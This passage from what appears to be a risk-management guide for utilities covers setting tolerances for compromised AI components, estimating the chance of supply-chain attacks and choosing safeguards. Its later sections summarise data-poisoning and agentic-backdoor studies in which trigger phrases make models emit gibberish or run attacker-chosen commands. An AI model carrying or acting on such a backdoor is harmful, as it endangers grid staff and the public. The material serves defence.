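Under the T/C rule, one loss of $60 million counts the same as twenty losses of $3 million. This is sensible for an organisation large enough to absorb either. The rule is also easy to explain and check, and it helps the organisation avoid spending heavily to prevent one spectacular event while many smaller ones do more damage in total.

A utility with $40 million in reserves would see it differently. It could survive a $3 million loss every few years, but a single loss of $60 million might bankrupt it. Such an organisation can use a stricter rule:

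p ≤ k / Cᵃ

The exponent a expresses how much more heavily large losses count. When a = 1, this is the first rule, with k = T. When a is greater than 1, the tolerated probability falls faster than the cost rises. The constant k sets the overall level, and the utility can choose it so that the two rules agree at some familiar cost. If they are to agree at $3 million with a = 2, then

k = 0.0333 × ($3 million)² = 3 × 10¹¹ (in dollars squared)

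At $60 million, the tolerated probability is then 3 × 10¹¹ / (6 × 10⁷)², or about 0.008%. That is once in 12,000 years, and one-twentieth of the probability the first rule tolerates.

| Cost of a compromise | a = 1 (the T/C rule) | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 50% | No limit | No limit |
| $3 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $60 million | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.008% |

"No limit" appears in the first row because the formula gives a figure above 100%. Below the cost at which the two rules agree, the stricter rule sets the higher limit. Nobody is likely to want that, so an operator that adopts the stricter rule should apply whichever limit is lower.

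Weighing disasters more heavily has some support when lives are at stake. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, says that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, and it wants judgements about safety to reflect this. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reports that researchers had questioned building such aversion into the calculations. It favours using the expected number of deaths, which follows the logic of the first rule.

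The case for an exponent above 1 seems stronger for money than for lives. Losing its last million can bankrupt a company, so that million matters more than the first it loses, whereas a tenth death is as bad as the first. The T/C rule is therefore a reasonable default, with the stricter rule for any loss that could close the organisation or leave a region without supply. These arguments don't establish whether a should be 1.5 or 2. A higher exponent also magnifies mistakes. If C is actually double the estimate, the correct limit is half the calculated one under the T/C rule but a quarter of it when a = 2.

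### Why deaths need a limit of their own

An operator could try to account for deaths by adding a sum of money to C for each one. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices. If a British utility used that figure with T = £100,000, the T/C rule would allow a 7.5% chance each year of killing somebody. If that risk were shared equally among a crew of ten, each member would face a yearly risk of 0.75%, more than seven times what HSE considers tolerable for workers.

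Cost-benefit analysis is meant to compare the cost of a safeguard with the good it does, and HSE says it cannot justify an intolerable risk. Who bears the loss also matters. When a utility misjudges a financial risk, the loss falls largely on the utility and its customers, but the utility's savings elsewhere cannot compensate a line worker who dies.

HSE's own approach puts a ceiling on the risk to each person. HSE first published it in 1988 in response to concern about nuclear power, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, sets out three regions. The figures are a person's chance of death per year:

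| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable if ALARP | From 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million | From 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep up good practice |

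The public limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", which describes households on an electricity network fairly well. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector. The limits are based on the activities that are hardest to control, so a utility shouldn't treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 as a target.

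The document is old, but HSE still relies on the framework and says its principles have not changed. HSE is reviewing the related guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change those principles (HSE, 2025). HSE doesn't offer the framework as guidance for companies, though some industry bodies use it for their own decisions.

### The test of gross disproportion

HSE's approach differs from the T/C rule mainly in its middle region, where an operator already below the limit must keep reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The T/C rule lets the operator stop once it is below the limit.

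The test comes from a case about a coal mine. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. It held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. So a safeguard that costs slightly more than it is worth still has to go in. In symbols, an operator may refuse a safeguard only if

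cost / benefit > disproportion factor

where the factor is greater than 1 and rises with the risk. HSE has no formula for it. HSE does report some rules of thumb, which its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 public inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Multiplying the money values of the deaths and injuries by that frequency and by 25 gives £9,283, the benefit of removing the risk entirely. If the company is expected to spend up to 10 times the benefit, it might have to spend up to about £93,000. That sum is small for a disaster on this scale because the explosion is so unlikely.

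Some of HSE's conditions would matter to a small utility or water company. An operator cannot cite lack of money as a reason to refuse a safeguard, because HSE judges a small company by the same standard as a large one. It also cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid established good practice, unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. When several options pass the test, it must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

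### From accidents to attacks

HSE developed these figures for industrial accidents, so using them for sabotage calls for care. It based the criterion for 50 deaths on the installations at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam, and the risk from a poisoned model differs at least as much from the risk at Canvey Island.

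One difficulty is estimating how often attacks will happen. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of many valves, and the estimate won't affect how the valves behave. But an attacker may look for the operator with the weakest safeguards, or wait for years before acting, so ten years without an attack are much weaker evidence of low risk than ten years without a stuck valve.

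Attacks can also happen together. If 100 chemical sites each just meet HSE's limit, a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people, and the accidents are independent, the country can expect one about every 50 years. If instead all the sites run the same model and a backdoor in it causes the deaths, an attacker could trigger every copy on the same day. The average would still be one death a year, but 5,000 people would die at once. Every site would still meet the limit, because HSE's criterion covers one site at a time.

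The ceilings on individual risk carry over better, because a death from sabotage is as serious as a death from a fall. They cover a person's risk from all causes at work, so the part from attacks on AI should be well below the ceiling. For the control-room assistant, the utility could keep 1 in 1,000 as a figure it must never approach and apply the disproportion test below it. It would still lack a trustworthy estimate of the frequency to use with either.

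### Limits stated as required safeguards

An operator can avoid part of this problem by stating its tolerance as a list of required safeguards. An auditor can check whether staff tested a model on an isolated machine before installing it, but cannot observe a probability of 0.17%.

US federal agencies rate each system low, moderate or high under FIPS 199 and FIPS 200, then start from the matching baseline in NIST's catalogue of security controls and adjust it to the system. The low baseline has roughly 150 controls and enhancements, the moderate about 290 and the high about 370. All three include some supply chain measures, such as a plan for managing supply chain risk. The moderate and high baselines add reviews of suppliers, and only the high baseline requires a programme to protect components against tampering.

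IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, classifies protection by the attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack, with moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation |
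| 4 | Sophisticated attack, with extensive resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation |

The operator divides its plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs, assesses the risk in each zone and gives it a target security level. It then compares the target with the level that its products can support and the level that the installed system achieves. This suits a utility whose office network and control room need different protection. But the levels are defined by the kind of attacker a zone must withstand, and a breach of a level 4 zone could do little harm. The operator therefore still has to consider criticality when it chooses the target.

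Neither scheme sets a limit on the risk that remains. A utility could have every control in the high baseline and still install a model that somebody poisoned before its publisher signed it. A zone built to level 4 has the same weakness, because the tampering took place outside it. In the joint principles, CISA and its partners list the lack of AI standards for operational technology as a difficulty, since current international standards mostly concern office and business systems. In *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), the announcement of a draft revision of its guide, NIST promises more detail on applying security controls in these settings, but the list of changes doesn't mention AI models.

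The two kinds of limit work best together. HSE combines them in a similar way, expecting good practice as a minimum whatever the estimated risk. The utility might allow a model of unknown origin for meeting summaries if the file cannot run code and the machine has no route to the control network. For the control-room assistant, it might require a record of who trained and altered the model, tests on an isolated machine, and regular practice with the written switching procedures. It would then use the numerical limit to decide whether these measures are enough.

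### Outright limits

For a few uses, an operator may decide that no safeguard would be enough. One example is the joint principles' advice against using language models for safety decisions in operational technology, which includes no threshold of cost or probability that would make the use acceptable. The advice concerns the physical safety of people and property, so it doesn't cover a model that sorts security alerts.

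CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They say operators should set thresholds for switching, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a standard of performance or safety. The agencies don't suggest values for these thresholds, and all of their advice is voluntary. Some laws, however, impose limits that an operator cannot relax.

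The utility has to work out what counts as a safety decision. An assistant that suggests a switching sequence is making one, regardless of the written procedures, if staff come to rely on it to confirm that no crew is on the line instead of confirming this by other means. A usable limit would be to never accept a language model's output as evidence that a line is safe to touch.

The utility should also write down the reason for the limit. The agencies' reason is unreliability, which a better model might reduce. But a more reliable model can still contain a backdoor, so an operator worried about tampering should keep the limit until it can rule one out. An outright limit makes most sense where the harm is irreversible, nobody can estimate its likelihood, and the job can be done another way.

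### Whether the numbers are too precise

An engineer might object that this arithmetic is falsely precise. Nobody knows how often attackers compromise the models that utilities use, so a limit of 0.17% could suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Even accident limits attract this kind of criticism. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 document, and they criticise the results in the title of their paper, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

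The objection applies to the estimate of risk more than to the limit. The operator chooses the limit, so it can be exact even if the estimate is poor, just as a speed limit is exact even if a car's speedometer is not. An operator that sets no figure still tolerates some risk whenever it approves a product, but its managers cannot tell whether they tolerated ten times as much in the last approval.

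The differences between uses are also larger than most of the errors in the estimates. The tolerated probability is 300 times higher at $0.2 million than at $60 million. If the utility has both costs wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the ratio is still more than 30. The utility can therefore be confident that the control room needs far stronger evidence than the meeting summaries, even though the second digit of each limit is uncertain. Rounding the limits to "one in two" and "one in 600" would make that uncertainty clearer.

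HSE notes in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that an operator which rejects a safeguard by a smaller margin than that has not made a convincing case. The utility can apply the same idea to its limits. If its estimates are good to within a factor of three, it should treat the $60 million use as within tolerance only when the estimated probability is below about 0.06%, a third of the 0.17% limit. An estimate between those two figures calls for better evidence or another safeguard.

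The objection is right at the strictest limits. No test or record available to a utility could distinguish a yearly probability of 0.008% from one of 0.1%, so a team that reports meeting the lower figure is guessing. Where the rule produces a number that small, the operator should replace it with required safeguards or an outright limit.

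## How to judge the likelihood that a component is compromised

The utility tolerates a yearly chance of about 0.17% that someone compromises its control-room assistant, so it needs to estimate the actual chance. It has no known rate to look up, but it can break the event into steps and judge the likelihood of each one separately. This helps because the utility can check some of the steps itself.

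### A chain of five steps

Tampering does harm only if five things happen. Somebody tries to attack a component (attempt) and manages to alter it (access). The altered version reaches the operator (delivery) and gets past its checks (evasion). It then does harm in the particular use (effect). The yearly likelihood is the product of the five probabilities:

p = attempt × access × delivery × evasion × effect

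Each factor is estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. Evasion, for example, is the share of tampered files that pass the operator's checks, which may be far higher than the share of all files that have been tampered with.

Suppose the utility uses one software library to connect its programs to its language model, and thieves tamper with such libraries to steal passwords. With invented figures, the chain might look like this:

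| Step | Meeting summaries | Control-room assistant | What the utility can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 50% | 50% | Only public reports |
| Access | 20% | 20% | Little, beyond how the supplier releases its software |
| Delivery | 10% | 2% | Its own update records |
| Evasion | 50% | 50% | Part of it, by planting harmless test files and counting how many staff catch |
| Effect | 80% | 10% | Most of it, from what the machine can reach and what the system may do |
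| Product | 0.4% | 0.01% | |

The figure for the control room is lower because the utility updates that machine only twice a year and gives it no route to the internet, so an attacker could not easily get a stolen password out. The utility can verify both arrangements because they are its own, whereas whether someone attempts an attack and gains access depends on events at other organisations.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps makes it easy to reach a low estimate. A team that wants a low answer can split one step into three parts, give each 50%, and get 12.5% for that step. Each probability should therefore correspond to a real obstacle that someone can name.

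The limit also covers compromise by any route, so the utility has to repeat the exercise for each component and add up the results. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. Ten libraries at 0.01% each would use up more than half of the 0.17%.

### Attacks on software packages

The public record of compromises is best for software. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python software packages. The code collected passwords and access keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

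The number of organisations that lost passwords could be much smaller than the 46,996 downloads, because automated systems may fetch one package many times. The number of machines affected could also be smaller, or it could be larger if companies downloaded the package once and copied it to hundreds of machines.

The length of the window helps with the delivery step. If an operator automatically fetches the newest version at regular intervals, and the attack starts at a random moment, its chance of fetching a bad version depends on the interval:

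| Interval between updates | Chance of an update during the 46 minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 1 day | 3.2% |
| 30 days | 0.1% |

An operator that had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version was safe. But other packages install LiteLLM automatically, so an operator may have it without choosing it. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions.

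The window was short partly by luck. According to Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys*, people noticed the attack because a bug in the malware crashed the computers it ran on. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for days, which would have given the operator that updates once a month a much higher chance of installing the compromised version.

LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software, so a tool meant to reduce risk was a weak point. By the end of March LiteLLM had a new release process with stronger checks, but attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. The March attack did not affect users of its official image for Docker, a system for distributing packaged software, but Arghire reports that in October the attackers distributed malicious packages through Docker as well as PyPI.

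A component from a well-known publisher can also be compromised. In November 2026, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework package and released two versions containing login-stealing malware in roughly half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes attackers who copied "skills", add-ons that equip an AI agent for a particular task, and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. An operator that examined its copy on the first day could have found nothing wrong, so a low estimate of the chance that a compromise has evaded detection holds only until the next update.

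These cases justify a high estimate of the likelihood of an attempted attack when a package is popular and handles passwords or access keys. They don't provide a rate for AI packages in general. LiteLLM is in the news because attackers succeeded twice, so its rate of compromise shouldn't be treated as typical.

### Malicious model files

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and recorded how each one interacted with the computer. They found that 23 of the files, about 0.03%, behaved maliciously, and confirmed each of these by hand. Some ran commands on the operating system, and others opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine.

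That is about 1 file in 3,400. Chance alone would allow a true figure between roughly 1 in 5,300 and 1 in 2,300, but the choice of files matters more. Digregorio and colleagues left out files above 16 GiB and the roughly 12% of collected files that needed extra software to run. They also loaded the models without using them, so they would have missed code that runs only after loading.

The count also depends on what qualifies as malicious. When Digregorio and colleagues re-examined 80 files that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, they reclassified 21 as harmless, mostly because the code only printed a message.

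The utility shouldn't just enter 1 in 3,400 in its chain, because it does not pick files at random. Its risk is probably lower if it takes a model from an established publisher, and higher if an attacker has uploaded a copy under a similar name and an employee is in a hurry. The figure is most useful as a rough check against assuming that no files are malicious, which is wrong, or that one in ten are, which is almost certainly too pessimistic.

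*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more malicious models, which its researchers disclosed to Hugging Face. Hugging Face removed one of them within two days, but this quick response doesn't show how long the model had been available before anyone reported it.

### Backdoors in a model's weights

In all these cases the malicious part is ordinary code. A backdoor can also be in the model's weights. The file then contains no malicious code, and the harm comes from the model's output. The evidence for this kind of backdoor comes from experiments.

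The best-known study of data poisoning is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

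Souly and colleagues found that the attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. A large training set therefore gives an operator no reason to lower its access figure. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison.

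They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether 250 documents could teach a model to do anything more complicated than produce gibberish. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor in one of their smaller experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones, and that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

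*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Hu, Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, addresses part of this. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. They poisoned only the initial training text and kept all later training clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

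The backdoor survived. In the strongest version, the 4-billion-parameter agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. With a different kind of trigger, it did so on 10.5%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary performance tests, which supports a high estimate of the chance that a compromise goes undetected if the operator relies on such tests.

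However, the harmful command took far more poisoned documents than the gibberish did. The main experiments used about 500,000, or 0.1% of the training text. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 for the weaker trigger, success fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4% in a single training run. Together, the two studies therefore don't show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent.

Success rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence about models many times larger. Commercial developers also add training stages that the experiment left out.

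Neither study shows how often anyone attempts this outside a laboratory. Digregorio and colleagues' count of malicious files doesn't help, because it covers attacks on the computer and excludes attacks on a model's predictions. Before choosing a figure, the utility should search incident reports for confirmed harm from a backdoor in model weights, ask its suppliers, and repeat the search at each review. It would learn more about how likely an attempt is from one well-documented case than from another experiment.

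The utility should therefore estimate the likelihood of software attacks separately from the likelihood of backdoors in the model's weights. It can base the software estimate on real incidents, but the backdoor estimate will be mostly judgement. If it averaged the two, the frequent password thefts would hide how little it knows about backdoors.

Hardware is among the components whose likelihood of compromise is uncertain. The security firm Eclypsium warns in a report that someone who tampers with a computer's firmware or system software could alter a model's output while the model runs (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). The firm describes a possible attack, not one it observed.

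### Why critical uses attract abler attackers

Unlike equipment faults, attacks are deliberate, and some attackers look for targets where they can do the most damage. The likelihood of an attack can therefore rise with the criticality of the use.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, considers attackers ranging from opportunists and criminals to groups that work for states. In its main example, which resembles the utility's control-room assistant, an attacker compromises a source of documents or updates that a grid operator's AI assistant relies on. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action while staff are under pressure. The review doesn't measure how much more often attackers choose such targets, so the claim that they do rests on reasoning.

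Able attackers are already active in the software supply chain. Amazon has linked a surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*. Such a group would change most of the figures in the chain at once. Suppose there is only a 5% chance each year that one tries to reach the utility's control room. It has a 50% chance of altering a component and, because it can wait for the next update, a 50% chance of delivering it. It evades the checks 80% of the time, and because it prepared for this control room, it does the intended harm half the time:

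0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5%

The likelihood of compromise is 0.5% a year, 50 times the 0.01% for password thieves, even though an attempt is one-tenth as likely. If a compromise would cost $60 million, the expected loss is $300,000 a year, three times the $100,000 tolerated.

Now suppose the utility had relied on a survey average, which showed that 1 in 1,000 organisations using the library suffers a compromise each year. Multiplying 0.1% by $60 million gives $60,000, and the utility approves the assistant. But nearly all the organisations in the survey are shops and offices that no state would want to attack, so the average, though accurate for them, is five times too low for the utility.

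This argument has limits. Thieves who steal every password they can don't choose their victims by criticality, so the estimate for untargeted attacks should not rise just because a use is critical. Critical systems may also have better protection. And a state that wants to cut off a town's power may find it simpler to trick an employee into revealing a password than to tamper with a model. These are reasons to estimate the likelihoods of targeted and untargeted attacks separately and add them, as the utility did with its two chains, instead of multiplying every likelihood by a criticality factor.

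Using a component can also expose an organization to attackers who are targeting the component's other users. If a small water company runs the same product as several large utilities, an attacker who is after the utilities may compromise the water company too, even if it seems an unlikely target. The company should therefore consider who else uses the product when it judges the attempt step.

### What to do when no rate is known

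Most of these figures are guesses, so an operator should write them as ranges. Suppose each of the five factors could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty in the product is a factor of about 3^√5, or 12. The true uncertainty is probably larger than 12 because the errors are probably not fully independent. For example, underestimating an attacker's skill would distort several factors together.

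Even so, ranges can be enough for a decision. The 0.4% estimate for the meeting summariser becomes a range of about 0.03% to 5%. If a stolen office password would cost the utility $200,000, the limit is 50%, far above the whole range, so the utility can stop its assessment there. For a targeted attack on the control room, the 0.5% estimate becomes a range of about 0.04% to 6%, which includes the limit of 0.17%. The utility needs better evidence or another safeguard before it can say that the assistant is within tolerance.

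The utility can also work backwards to find the value at which its decision would change. Dividing the limit by the product of the factors it can judge gives the highest value that the unknown factor may have. If that value is more than 100%, the utility doesn't need to know the factor. If it is lower, the utility can ask whether the true value could plausibly exceed it, which is usually easier than estimating the true value.

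A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that a component is safe. In *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (2026), Arghire describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023 on NPM, a public source of JavaScript packages. News of the campaign came in October 2026. The campaign was not specific to AI, but AI systems use ordinary packages too. According to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026), public security warnings did not cover all of the packages. An operator that checked its software against those warnings could have missed installed malware.

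A clean record has to be long to show that compromise is rare. As a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Suppose 25 utilities have used an assistant for two years without a known compromise. That is 50 utility-years, so the yearly rate could be as high as 6%. To support a rate below 0.17%, the record would have to cover about 1,800 utility-years. If utilities notice only one compromise in ten, it would have to cover about 18,000. Even a very long record would be weak evidence against a backdoor that has not yet been triggered, because there would be nothing to notice.

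### Ratings derived by fixed rules

With so much judgement involved, two teams may reach different answers from the same facts. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (October 2026), Huang, Halak and Kang try to solve this by using fixed rules to derive ratings from evidence.

An assessor inspects specified files in a software project, such as its list of package versions or its security policy, and gives each safeguard a score from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The full method has 62 safeguards, of which the researchers used the 15 that leave evidence in a public code repository. A program then works out the strength of each countermeasure, which may need several safeguards:

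strength = min(weakest mandatory safeguard, strongest alternative)

The program uses these strengths to rate how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3. The techniques come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the tests covered 54 of them. If any core countermeasure to a technique has a strength of 0, the technique gets a 3, however strong the others are.

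The same scores always produce the same ratings, and anyone can trace a rating back to the files behind it. Huang and colleagues also proved that every combination of scores gets a rating and that improving a safeguard never makes an attack look more feasible. When they added a software bill of materials and automatic code scanning to a copy of KServe, an open-source tool for running models, the rating fell for one technique out of 54 and stayed at 3 for another 19. That result would be useful to a customer whose supplier promotes a new scanner.

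The scoring still depends on human judgment. Two assessors scored 15 safeguards in each of two projects and agreed exactly on 60% of the 30 scores. Eleven of the other 12 differed by one level, which Huang and colleagues consider unlikely to affect the ratings much. But in 7 of those 12, only one assessor gave a 0, and a 0 can raise a technique to the highest rating.

The ratings also depend on rules that people choose. When Huang and colleagues made every safeguard mandatory, all 54 techniques were rated 3 in all five projects they tested, and improving the safeguards did not change the ratings. The method also counts a safeguard as absent if the assessor finds no evidence of it in the files, so a supplier with good private procedures could get a worse rating than it deserves.

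Huang and colleagues state that feasibility is "not a probability". Their method assumes that the attacker already has a suitable position, such as influence over a supplier, and may keep trying. In the tests, the researchers gave every technique the same impact. The ratings are evidence about the access and evasion steps in the chain, but not about whether anyone will attempt an attack. They also can't be used in the multiplication, because a rating of 3 does not mean three times as likely as a rating of 1.

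The utility could use the method to compare two suppliers or to see whether one is improving from year to year, as long as it applies the same version of the rules each time. It should not take a good result as evidence about the model's weights. None of the 15 safeguards in the tests involves examining the training data, so a project could get full marks and still distribute a poisoned model.

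## What each safeguard removes and what it costs

The utility estimated a 0.5% yearly chance that an able attacker does harm through its control-room assistant, and it tolerates about 0.17%. To use the assistant, it has to cut that chance to about a third or limit the harm a compromised assistant could do. Most safeguards affect only one or two of the five steps in an attack (attempt, access, delivery, evasion and effect), so the utility needs to know which steps each safeguard affects and what an attacker could still do.

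Choosing among safeguards also requires knowing what they cost, and good figures don't exist. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend more than a dozen measures in their joint guidance but give no cost for any of them. An operator can still rank the measures roughly by the work and equipment they require.

### Safe file formats

The easiest safeguard is to refuse model files that can run code. Some formats store the weights together with instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. A weights-only format holds only numbers and labels, so it contains no instructions to run. If a model comes only in an executable format, the operator can often set the loading software to read the weights and reject everything else. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that such methods "rarely have significant downsides" and advise operators to use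 them where possible.

A weights-only format is designed to prevent malicious behavior while a model file loads. All 23 malicious files that Digregorio and colleagues found on Hugging Face showed such behavior during loading, but there are no good figures for how many attacks the format prevents. Its main drawback is the time an engineer needs to convert an older file, preferably on an isolated machine.

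A safe format has no effect on a backdoor in the weights. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, although another program would have to reassemble and run them. Operators also lose the format's protection if the model needs a separate program from its publisher and they run that program without checking it.

### Hashes, signatures and fixed versions

Comparing a file's hash with the one the publisher signed takes little computing time. It lets the operator detect whether the file was swapped during delivery, but it doesn't reveal tampering made before the publisher signed the file.

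If the utility recomputes the hash each time the control-room machine loads the model, it can also catch tampering on its own servers. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, warns in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that an insider could alter weights in storage.

The Coalition recommends pinning each software library to a specific version and checking its hash. In March 2026, this protected the operators that had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version. But a pinned version also misses security fixes, so someone has to follow the supplier's announcements and decide which updates are urgent. Neither measure works for a vendor-hosted model, because the operator has no file to check.

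### AI bills of materials

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the national cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published the minimum elements that it thinks an AI bill of materials should contain. There are 50 of them, in seven groups:

| Group | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with what tool, and the author's signature |
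| System | 9 | Components, producer, version, data flows and intended application |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, training method, and any earlier model it derives from |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, collection method, hash, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security | 4 | Safeguards in place, certificates, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
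| Performance | 2 | Measures of security and of operation, such as resistance to manipulation and uptime |

These are in addition to the ordinary list of software components. CISA and its partners issued new minimum elements for that list in July 2026 (*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*).

A bill of materials can limit the harm from an attack by shortening the search for affected systems, though it doesn't prevent the attack. After the attacks on LiteLLM, an operator with an up-to-date list of each system's components could have searched for the name in minutes, even if another package had installed LiteLLM. Entries on a model's ancestry can also show that two vendors' products derive from the same model, which the operator needs to know when looking for common-mode failures.

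The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says a list is not enough by itself and that operators need to connect it to tools that track vulnerabilities. The group also considered an element for how autonomous a system is, which would help operators judge the impact of a compromise, but left it out. Operators have to get that information from their own criticality ratings.

The elements are voluntary, and a supplier may enter "unknown" for some, such as a version number or a hash. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a voluntary list can't set a minimum standard. They think suppliers can already provide names, versions, hashes, licences and the immediate source of a dataset. The data's original source and processing history are much harder to record, and many of the largest developers treat this information as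 a trade secret.

The suppliers of the most widely used models are therefore the least likely to give an operator the history of the data, the information that would help most in judging the risk of poisoning. Friedman and Leiserson suggest recording each gap as a "known unknown". The utility can accept such a gap for the meeting summariser but could use the same gap as a reason to choose another model for the control-room assistant.

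No reliable figure exists for the cost of producing or maintaining these lists. Friedman and Leiserson expect the lack of an agreed minimum to raise costs because suppliers may collect data that nobody uses or prepare a different list for each customer.

### Scanning model files

A scanner searches a file for known signs of malicious code, or loads the file in a sealed environment and records what the file does. Both methods affect the evasion step. Some scanners are free, so the main expense is the time staff spend running them and investigating alarms.

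The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners caution that the effectiveness of security tools for AI "can be hard to verify", and advise users to assess tools themselves before relying on them. The utility can test a scanner by planting harmless test files. A scanner adds less if the utility already requires weights-only files, because most of what the scanner looks for can no longer run. It is then mainly useful for checking the accompanying software and finding malware hidden in the weights.

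The Coalition for Secure AI describes a way to continue the check after installation. Staff record which functions a model's software normally calls during testing and compare them with the functions it calls in use. If a summariser that has only ever read text tries to open a network connection, the difference should raise an alarm. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor that only changes the wording of an answer.

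### Quarantine and testing before each update

Quarantine means keeping a new component on an isolated machine until staff have tested it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend quarantine for outside data and want operators to test every new model version before approving it.

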